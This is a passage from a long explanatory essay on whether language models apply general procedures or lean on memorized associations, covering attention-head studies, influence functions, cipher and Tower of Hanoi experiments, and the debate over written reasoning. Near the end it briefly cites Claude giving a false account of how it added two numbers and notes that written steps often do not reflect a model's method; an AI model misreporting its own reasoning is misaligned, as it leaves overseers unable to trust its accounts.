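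The wasp is a more useful comparison than the paper computer because it suggests testing whether a model's parts still work together when circumstances change. The simplicity of the parts doesn't settle the dispute, since even a pocket calculator is made of parts that can't add. Claude uses the same rule for last digits in written sums, observation times and journal volumes, so the rule isn't a fixed routine for written sums. GPT-4, however, mostly failed to extend its addition to base 9.

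## Can a model represent a rule apart from the words it applies to?

A general procedure has to be separable from the things it operates on. One of the simplest tests of this is a repeating pattern:

- cat dog cat
- pen sun pen
- fox map …

The missing word is "fox". In this pattern, which researchers write as ABA, the third word repeats the first. In the pattern ABB, it repeats the second, so "fox map" would continue with "map". Both rules hold for any words. To follow them, a system has to represent "the first word" separately from "cat" or "fox" and link it to a particular word for only one line. This is called variable binding. "The first word" is the variable, and "fox" is its value in the third line. The aunt rule needs it too, because x is Lisa in one problem and somebody else in the next.

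Psychologists have long used such patterns to study how people learn rules. A well-known 1999 experiment tested seven-month-old infants on them.

### Three kinds of attention head

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on prompts like the one above, with random tokens such as "iac" and "ilege" in place of familiar words. Each prompt had two complete lines and a third that lacked its last token. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly. No token appeared in more than one line, so the model couldn't copy whatever had followed the same token earlier.

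Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages, with a different kind of attention head for each:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn words into variables. At the second "cat", they attend to the first "cat" and copy its place in the line instead of the word itself. The internal state at that position now contains something like "A".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the pattern. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third word of each complete line, where they find A both times, and predict another A.
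3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, turn the variable back into a word. They attend to the word that A stands for in the unfinished line and copy "fox".

The main evidence comes from activation patching. To find heads that carry variables, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer:

- cat dog cat, pen sun pen, fox map → fox (ABA)
- dog cat cat, sun pen pen, map fox → fox (ABB)

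In both prompts, the complete lines end in "cat" and "pen". The researchers ran the ABA prompt but replaced a head's output at those two words with its output from the ABB prompt. If the head carries only the word, nothing should change, because the word is the same. If it carries the variable, the model should move toward "map", which is the right answer to neither prompt. They measured this as

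s = [f\*(map) − f\*(fox)] − [f(map) − f(fox)]

where f is the model's score for a word before the replacement and f\* its score afterwards. If "fox" led "map" by 6 before and by 4 afterwards, then s = −4 − (−6) = 2. A positive s means that the model moved toward "map", but not necessarily that its answer changed.

To find symbolic induction heads, they made the same replacement at the end of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule and swapped "fox map" for "map fox", which changes the word but not the variable. Each test picked out a fairly small set of heads, and the three sets appeared across the layers in the expected order. Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of the model's 5,120 heads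 to get the same effect.

The heads also attended to the positions the account predicts. For example, symbol abstraction heads attended from the third word to the first in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts.

Finally, Yang and colleagues compared each head's output across many prompts. If a head represents variables, its outputs should be alike whenever the variable is the same, whatever the word. If it represents words, they should be alike whenever the word is the same. These are the correlations with each prediction:

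| Kind of head | Same variable | Same word |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads evidently keep some information about the word, but they also represent the variable in a form that doesn't depend on the word. A probe trained to tell A from B on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set. The match with variables was weaker on prompts the model got wrong, as one would expect if the model needs the variables to answer.

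In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues suggested that the leftover information about words might explain some content effects, but they did not test this. If they are right, belief bias would be a flaw in a mechanism for following rules rather than evidence that the mechanism is missing.

### Beyond "cat dog cat"

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models. With ten example lines, all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models completed the patterns almost perfectly, and all had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

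They also gave Llama 3.1 70B two harder tasks. In one, the model had to apply a change shown in example letter strings, such as [i j k] becoming [i j l], to a new string. It got 99.2% right when the last letter moved forward in the alphabet and 82.0% when the first letter moved back. In the other, it completed word pairs such as "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic : …", where the answer is "idle". It ranked the right word above a single wrong alternative in 88.4% of the problems about opposites and 77.0% of those about synonyms, where guessing would score 50%.

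Patching found the same three stages in both tasks, but not always the same heads. Symbolic induction heads' scores on synonyms and opposites correlated at −0.63, so the heads that mattered most for one tended to matter less for the other. The heads that mattered for ABA patterns overlapped only moderately with those for letter strings, and less with those for word pairs. The model seems to have several mechanisms with a similar layout rather than one general mechanism for applying rules.

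The harder tasks also need more than variables. In the letter strings, the retrieval heads appear to fetch the old letter before later MLPs compute its neighbour in the alphabet. Getting from "energetic" to "idle" requires a learned link between the two words as opposites. A model can therefore use a variable to select a word and an association to turn that word into the answer.

Yang and colleagues describe their results as "strikingly at odds" with the idea that language models are stochastic parrots. That seems right about the mechanism, since random tokens have no history of appearing together. But completing an ABA pattern requires only one comparison and one copying step. The aunt rule is more demanding, because the model has to notice that the same Alice appears in two facts and combine them into a third. Yang and colleagues' experiments don't show that a model uses the same kind of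 heads to do this or to answer ordinary questions.

### What makes a network learn the rule?

Nobody designed these heads, so something in training must produce them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) looked for the cause by training networks from scratch, so they could control all the training data. Webb also co-wrote the earlier study. Most of the networks used GPT-2 Small's design, with 12 layers and roughly 90 million weights, but they trained only on pattern problems. Each problem had one complete line and the first two words of another.

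To measure whether a network represented the rule separately from the words, Li and Webb averaged its internal state at the third word over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. Call these averages e_A and e_B. Then, in a new ABA prompt, they changed the state z at the third word:

z → z − e_A + e_B

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer. The averages come from prompts with different words, so a high flip rate means the network stores the rule in much the same form regardless of the words.

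Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training problems | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always play the same role | all | about 0% | none | 98% |

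The networks trained on only 200 problems memorized them and failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is expected. In the last row, every word always plays the same role. For example, "cat" might appear only as A and "dog" only as B. If the third word is "cat", the pattern is therefore always ABA, and the network can learn this without checking whether "cat" matches the first word. Networks trained this way correctly answered nearly all new problems of the same kind.

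Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A became B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words now failed, as expected if they had learned each word's usual role. Networks with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded, although relying on each word's usual role would have worked throughout their training. Learning to compare two words is presumably easier than learning the role of each of several thousand.

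This is unusually direct evidence on whether models learn associations or procedures. Networks with the same architecture learned one or the other depending on their training data, and ordinary test questions did not show which.

The experiment on fixed roles found a flip rate of 98% when there were two rules and no fixed roles. It used 100 words, according to the paper's appendix, so this seems to be the same task on which the vocabulary experiment found a flip rate of 5%. The two experiments used different amounts of training data, which may explain the gap, but Li and Webb don't discuss it.

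The flip rate also changes during training. With 50 or 100 words, the networks became accurate long before their flip rate rose sharply. This resembles the shift from memorization in modular addition, except that here the early method already worked on new problems. A far smaller network, with about half a million weights, took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was 96% by then. Li and Webb suggest it was too small to use the shortcut.

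The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that might help with variables, and the flip rate stayed at 90–100%. Even a plain MLP with no attention had a 100% flip rate in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps to become accurate.

That result also makes the flip rate slightly weaker evidence of symbolic reasoning. With two rules, the network only has to record whether the third word matches the first, which doesn't require a general system for handling variables. Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in their transformers, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the network stored the two words of the unfinished line in separate parts of its internal state and rotated them, depending on the rule, so that the right one became the output. The study is therefore better evidence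 of how a network learns to detect a rule than of how Llama came to apply one.

A second task is closer to the aunt example. A network reads something like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall", so it has to track who has which attribute. Here a flip means the network gives the other person's attribute after a similar change to its internal state. The flip rate was 100% when any token could be a name or an attribute, and 44% when each token could be only one of them. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it was 23%.

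These experiments also help explain why GPT-2 did so badly in Yang and colleagues' tests. A network with GPT-2 Small's design can learn to complete ABA patterns well, and *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even two layers are enough to learn an abstract template. GPT-2's training is therefore a more likely cause of its poor results than its design.

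### Which documents teach a model to reason?

A chatbot learns from ordinary text, which contains very few exercises like "cat dog cat". To find out which documents matter for a particular answer, one could remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see how the answer changes. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

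I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its loss (prediction error) on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on the document changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The product −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would change if the document counted for more in training, and multiplying by ∇f converts this into an estimated change in the answer's log-probability.

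Take a model with a single weight. Suppose that ∇L is −4, so that raising the weight reduces the loss on the document, that H is 2, and that the log-probability of the answer rises by 0.5 for each unit of weight. Then

I = −0.5 × ½ × (−4) = 1

An influence of 1 corresponds to an increase of 1 in the log-probability, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million documents from the models' training data, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, by their influence on 80 answers from each model. Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half asked for simple mathematics:

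- two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model
- the slope of a line through two points, for both models
- linear equations, for the larger model

The models wrote out their working for the math problems, and Ruis and colleagues chose types that each model got right at least 80% of the time.

They then looked for each question's answer in its 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

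The influential documents for the mathematical questions often contained a method. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included web code that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1) and a school exercise that asks for the same formula. For a line through (1, 2) and (3, 8), the formula gives a slope of (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3. Documents that gave the method in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

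A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. For most factual questions there was no such correlation. We would expect this difference if the model learns facts one at a time but learns a method once and uses it for many problems. To check whether similar wording explained the correlation, Ruis and colleagues tested similarly worded questions that required no reasoning, and they mostly found no correlation. But they found that some of the correlation among the mathematical questions came from how the working was laid out.

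Code seems to matter for more than problems about slopes. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematics as in the training data overall. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less likely, so these results don't establish that code is generally good for reasoning.

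### How far can we trust the estimates?

Ruis and colleagues ranked only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed rare but very influential documents that contain the answers. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain some of the answers. When they searched part of the sample, they found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that did not rank among the top 500.

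That reply is fair for arithmetic but weaker for the other two types of problem, where the same search found answers to only three steps. The larger model's mathematical questions were all about slopes and equations, so its score of zero may mean only that there were almost no answers to find.

The method also involves several approximations. It covers only the MLP weights and treats attention as fixed, although attention heads carry out all three stages that Yang and colleagues describe. It leaves out the later training on instructions, and it estimates the effect on the probability of a whole written answer, not on whether the answer is correct. To check whether documents that affect this probability also affect accuracy, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from the data for a smaller training run and trained the model again. Accuracy fell significantly more than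 when they removed the same number of documents at random.

Even a perfect estimate would not fully settle the dispute. A document that explains slopes supplies the method but also the vocabulary and layout of a typical solution, which make the model's written answer more probable. And a model trained on thousands of worked sums may learn a set of heuristics instead of one procedure. The results are good evidence against the view that models look up stored answers to such problems, but weaker evidence about what models learn instead.

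Changing the training data gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before they see ordinary text, and reports that this improves their later learning of language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that different kinds of this data improve different abilities. Associations between particular words don't easily explain these improvements, because the data has almost no meaningful content.

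### Removing memorized text from the weights

If models learn methods and facts differently, they may also store them differently. Merullo and colleagues found that removing memorized text had mixed effects on other abilities. They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public, so they could find passages in it that the model continued word for word.

They separated memorized text from the rest by its effect on the curvature of the loss, the same quantity that H describes in influence functions. If many documents depend on a certain combination of weights, changing it increases the loss on all of them, so its average curvature is high. A combination that matters for only one recited passage has a sharp effect on that passage but almost none on anything else, so its average is low. Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature combinations from the MLPs in three layers and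 compared the model's scores with its original ones:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit barely affected some tasks, including one in an invented language, similar to pig Latin, whose rules the model had to take from the prompt. Among facts, the edit affected rare ones most. The model's accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78% relative to its original score, while its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

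A school problem about sheep shows how specific the damage to arithmetic could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model set up the solution correctly, working out 80 and 160 and writing 20 + 80 + 160, but the original gave the total as 260 and the edited model gave 220. Some of the edited model's other answers differed more from the original's.

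Merullo and colleagues mention two possible explanations. The model may have memorized its sums, or exact calculation may depend on parts of the weights with few other uses. Their method can't distinguish between them. If only a small share of documents needs addition, even a perfectly general mechanism for it would have low average curvature, and the edit would remove it along with the recited passages. The circular positions that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models could be such a mechanism.

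These results seem to conflict with those of Ruis and colleagues, who found that models do simple arithmetic by applying a method rather than recalling answers. One possible explanation is that Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole of the written working, and the sheep problem shows that a model can lay out the steps without calculating each one correctly. Documents that show a method may teach the model which steps to take, while the sums themselves depend on more specialized weights. The conflict could also arise because the two studies used different models.

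### Why a rare rule needs a larger model

In Li and Webb's experiments, a tiny network learned the general rule directly, but it had nothing else to learn. In ordinary training, a rule competes with everything else in the text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this competition by adding invented tasks to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. One task was to compare two of 100 random tokens according to a hidden order, and another was modular addition with tokens in place of numbers. The researchers trained the models on half of the possible problems and kept the other half for testing.

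Huang and colleagues varied how often the problems appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task from much rarer examples than smaller models did, and also solved problems they had not seen. Only larger models that frequently saw modular addition problems learned to solve new ones.

Their explanation is that a small model keeps overwriting what it has learned. Each batch of ordinary text changes the weights that the rare task uses, so most of the progress is gone before the next example arrives. They checked whether the changes due to ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the comparison task. The two often overlapped by chance in a model with 20 million weights but were almost unrelated in one with a billion, so ordinary text did little to disturb what the larger model had learned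 about the task.

Huang and colleagues also found that models learned the comparison task less well when the same total number of examples came in larger, less frequent groups. They infer that remembering particular examples can help a model find the rule behind them, because the model can build on old examples when new ones arrive. If so, the memorization that Merullo and colleagues removed from a trained model might have been useful while the model was still learning.

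## Does writing out the steps make a model follow a procedure?

Most studies of models' internals look at tasks that a model completes without writing out any steps. Writing out the steps first often raises accuracy a great deal, as it did when Pashby's models could reason about "nuk" and "wug" before answering. This could be because the model is following a procedure, with each written step using the result of the one before. Or the steps could just be the sort of text that usually comes before a right answer, and so make that answer more probable.

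### Why written steps can help

A transformer sends information through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Llama 3 8B has 32. If a calculation takes 100 operations that each need the previous result, the model may not have enough layers to finish it before writing the first token of the answer.

Writing out the steps avoids this limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so the first layer can use a result from the last. In a 32-layer model, an answer that follows 100 written tokens can depend on a chain of about 3,200 layers instead of 32. Attention heads can also read the model's earlier internal states, but only those from lower layers, so only written text can carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

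But a model doesn't have to use its text this way. To find out whether it does, we need a task that has known steps and both common and rare versions that require the same method.

### Shift ciphers

In a shift cipher, each letter of a message moves k places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. To decode it, we number the letters from 0 (A) to 25 (Z) and move each one back:

plain letter = (coded letter − k) mod 26

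Take FDW, with a shift of 3:

1. F is 5, and 5 − 3 = 2, which is C.
2. D is 3, and 3 − 3 = 0, which is A.
3. W is 22, and 22 − 3 = 19, which is T.

The word is CAT. The same subtraction works for all 25 shifts, and for nonsense as well as for real words.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would decode some shift ciphers much more accurately than others, because some shifts are much more common in training text. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, tutorials often use 1, and Julius Caesar used 3. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences at each shift, without asking it to write out the steps. It decoded 82% of them at a shift of 1, 76% at 3, at least half at 13, and less than 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2.

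No sensible procedure would work for shifts of 1 and 3 but not for 2. GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences but only 13% of sentences with unusual words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

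P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one output fits a coded message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second shouldn't matter. But if a model doesn't decode the letters with certainty, the first factor will be above zero for several candidates. Suppose it is 10 times as high for HOUSF as for HOUSE, but HOUSE is 1,000 times as common in text. The model will then give HOUSE 100 times the probability of HOUSF.

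Familiarity explains GPT-4's sorting results better than difficulty does. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. With lists of numbers, where both orders are common, it scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

### Decoding one letter at a time

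In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested whether these effects persist when a model writes out each letter. They used seven-letter strings, from common words to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Writing out the steps raised GPT-4's accuracy from zero at most shifts to an average of 32%. GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same puzzle used numbers instead of letters, so it could evidently do the subtraction.

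They compared several ways in which a model might work, each of which predicts a different pattern:

| If the model | its accuracy should |
|---|---|
| applies the rule exactly | be 100% at every shift |
| applies the rule but makes slips | fall as the number of places grows |
| recalls shifts it has often seen | peak at the common shifts |
| leans toward likely answers | be higher for real words |

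GPT-4 showed the last three patterns at once, and so did Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B.

The slips are easy to model. A letter can go back k places or forward 26 − k, whichever is shorter. If each place counts as one small operation that succeeds with probability q, the chance of getting all seven letters right is

q^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

With q = 0.99, the formula gives 93% at a shift of 1, 66% at 6 and 40% at 13, then rises back to 93% at 25. GPT-4's accuracy also fell as the shift grew to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts, but it jumped at 13, where the formula gives its lowest value. A statistical analysis found that the number of places, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a clear, separate effect on accuracy.

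Some of GPT-4's wrong letters came from shifting the right distance in the wrong direction. With a shift of 20, the letter U should go back 20 places, or forward 6, to A. GPT-4 sometimes went forward 20 instead, which gives O. Associations between words wouldn't produce this mistake.

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote with the answer it then gave. These are counts out of 100 words in each row:

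| | All written letters right | Final answer right | Answer right despite a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift of 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Common words, shift of 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Nonsense, shift of 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Nonsense, shift of 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

The scores in the first column are nearly the same for real words and nonsense, and they are no better with a shift of 13, but the scores for the final answers range from 8 to 70. So in these four conditions, probability and memory had most of their effect when GPT-4 put the letters together at the end. It often corrected its own mistakes when the result was a common word, but it also often changed nonsense that it had decoded correctly. With a shift of 13, it could presumably also go straight from the coded word to the answer, which would explain why it recovered from wrong letters more often.

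This is good evidence for a mixed account. An exact procedure would not have made these errors, and associations alone can't explain why accuracy depends on the distance or why GPT-4 confused the directions. The letter-by-letter working looks like an unreliable procedure, while the last step strongly favors usual answers. But this is only one task, and the table covers only two of the shifts.

The text GPT-4 wrote also mattered. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to decode each letter as before but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level it had reached with no steps. The extra passes through the network were evidently not enough without the letters in the output. Mistakes in the worked example in its prompt made little difference.

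Training a model to reason weakens these effects but doesn't remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the earlier tasks to o1-preview. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, but it did worse on the rare versions when the problems were harder, for instance when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i". On one rare task it was right 99.9% of the time but wrote far more tokens than on the common version. Familiar meanings also misled DeepSeek R1, a later reasoning model, which sometimes answered a coded sum as if it weren't coded.

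### Multiplication from familiar pieces

Dziri and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical about longer calculations, such as multiplying two large numbers, which takes many small steps. In *Faith and Fate*, they argued that transformers match parts of a calculation to similar parts in their training data instead of working through the steps systematically. A model that does this should solve new problems made of familiar parts but fail on larger ones that combine the parts in unfamiliar ways.

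The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because school multiplication relies on memorized pieces too. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, use the example of 5847 × 2:

1. 7 × 2 = 14. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. Write 9 and carry nothing.
3. 8 × 2 = 16. Write 6 and carry 1.
4. 5 × 2 + 1 = 11. Write 11.

To multiply 5847 by 2, a person starts with 7 × 2 = 14, writes the 4, carries the 1, and continues column by column to reach 11694. Most people recall that 7 × 2 is 14 without working it out, but the method is still a procedure because the same rule determines what to do in every column. Ben Slama and Armetta trained a small Llama model on the separate skills, such as multiplying two digits or picking out the third digit of a number, and then on whole calculations written out step by step. They report that this training substantially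 improved how well the model generalized. A model can therefore match familiar pieces and still follow a procedure, if it selects and orders them by a general rule.

A model can apply the right procedure and still do poorly on long problems, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 40-step calculation correctly about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰) and a 200-step calculation about 13% of the time. Poor results on long problems therefore don't show whether a model is following a procedure or relying on token associations.

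### The Tower of Hanoi

The same difficulty affects *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the best-known study of written reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and used a program to check every move.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of disks:

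1. Move all the disks except the largest to the middle peg, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other disks on top of it, again using this procedure.

If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they usually had plenty of room left in their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had no problem-solving ability that generalizes.

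The collapse alone is weak evidence for this. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve puzzles with five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% and eight disks 8%. Shojaee and colleagues did rule out one source of wrong moves, the random choice among probable tokens. DeepSeek R1 failed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token, but solved 18% of those puzzles with random choice. However, the most probable token can itself be the wrong move.

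Two of their other findings are harder to explain away:

- **Where the mistakes came.** With a constant rate of slips, the first mistake should come at about the same move however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.
- **Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles.** Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. In a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, it went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of the second puzzle are rarer on the web.

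They also put the solution procedure in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point. Not knowing the method therefore can't have been the main problem. The models couldn't carry it out reliably for that long.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure from Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves and then tried to move disk 5 onto a smaller disk. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move moves the smallest disk, so the model's 23rd move broke even the simplest part of the pattern. It continued through move 63 and then wrote that it had finished, although 63 is the right number of moves for six disks and seven take 127.

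### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics replied to Shojaee and colleagues within weeks, and one objection was that the token limit was too low for models to write out long solutions. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens a move, a complete list would be several times longer than the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test that asked models for a short program to print the moves instead of the full list. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, did this very accurately.

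This shows that the models could state the procedure, but not that they could carry it out. They may have recalled the program, since it is a common textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the failures began well inside the limit, with the first mistake around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. They dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks from a revised version of the paper, and their answer is convincing for the smaller ones.

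Critics were right that the first version of the paper counted unsolvable river crossings as failures. In this puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't get across. The revision leaves these cases out. Shojaee and colleagues point out that most of the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

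Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each reply short, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new request from the position Gemini had reached. Gemini still did badly from about eight disks, so long replies were not the only problem. Two copies of the model sharing the work did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving them back and forth without progress. Asking in stages doesn't remove the effect of slips, though, because one wrong move among the 255 needed for eight disks still spoils the solution.

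Gemini did much better on the river crossings, where it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This version has an easy solution in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the pattern repeats until everyone is over. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, and Gemini could repeat the pattern that many times without a mistake. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a far smaller puzzle with few safe moves. Solution length is evidently a poor guide to how well these models did on a puzzle. They could follow a simple loop for a long time, but had trouble when each move depended on a more complicated position.

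### Do the steps have to be right?

By 2026 the debate had shifted to whether the written steps mean anything. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, presents the views of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI.

Kambhampati's group replaced the correct written steps on a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse. A model the group trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution. In other research, models did well with strings of dots in place of written reasoning. Research also found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open reasoning models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati thinks models do "approximate retrieval", his term for something between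 pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps are like words people mumble to jog their memory.

Training probably explains why the dots helped, while GPT-4 lost nearly all the benefit of its steps in the asterisk experiment. Prabhakar and colleagues note that models can learn to use meaningless tokens if developers train them to, and GPT-4 apparently had no such training. Dots give the network more positions to work in, but a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer.

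These findings undermine the idea that a model's written steps reveal its method. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is further evidence against that idea, as are the 55 common words that GPT-4 decoded correctly after writing wrong letters. These results are weaker evidence that models follow no procedure, because a model could carry out a sound method internally and write something unrelated. Replacing the written steps would then not make its answers worse.

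Bubeck, who works for the company that makes GPT-5.5, called the Apple results "wrong". According to Quanta Magazine, he blames a training quirk that affected older models but is absent from GPT-5.5 and later ones. He thought it would be interesting to revisit the puzzles but cited no rerun of them. Still, newer models have clearly improved at similar tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Corrêa and colleagues' disguised planning problems as DeepSeek R1, one of the models in the Apple study.

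Kambhampati accepts that models have improved, but he thinks training has extended how many steps they can manage, mostly without teaching them the underlying algorithm. If he is right, GPT-5.5 and its successors should still fail when puzzles get large enough, and at smaller sizes on unfamiliar puzzles than on equally difficult familiar ones. If they have learned the algorithm, accuracy should decline only as fast as occasional slips would predict. A rerun that recorded where each first mistake occurred could distinguish between these explanations.

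### Proofs that nobody had written before

The strongest evidence that models can produce long chains of valid steps now comes from mathematics. OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October 2026. Christopher Sogge stated the conjecture, which concerns how much time waves can stay sharply focused, in 1991. The proof covers every spatial dimension, Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports. Human mathematicians had proved only the two-dimensional case, in 2019. OpenAI's models produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean followed a day later, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. Lean is a language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from the earlier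 ones.

The models can't have recalled this proof, because none existed. Some problems that people describe as open already have published solutions. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the list of problems had missed. But specialists are very unlikely to have overlooked a proof of a conjecture as prominent as local smoothing.

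When a model decodes a cipher or does a sum, it can reach the right answer through wrong steps. A proof checked in Lean also rules this out, because the steps are the answer and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Kambhampati's experiments concern the text a model writes before its answer, so they don't count against the proof itself.

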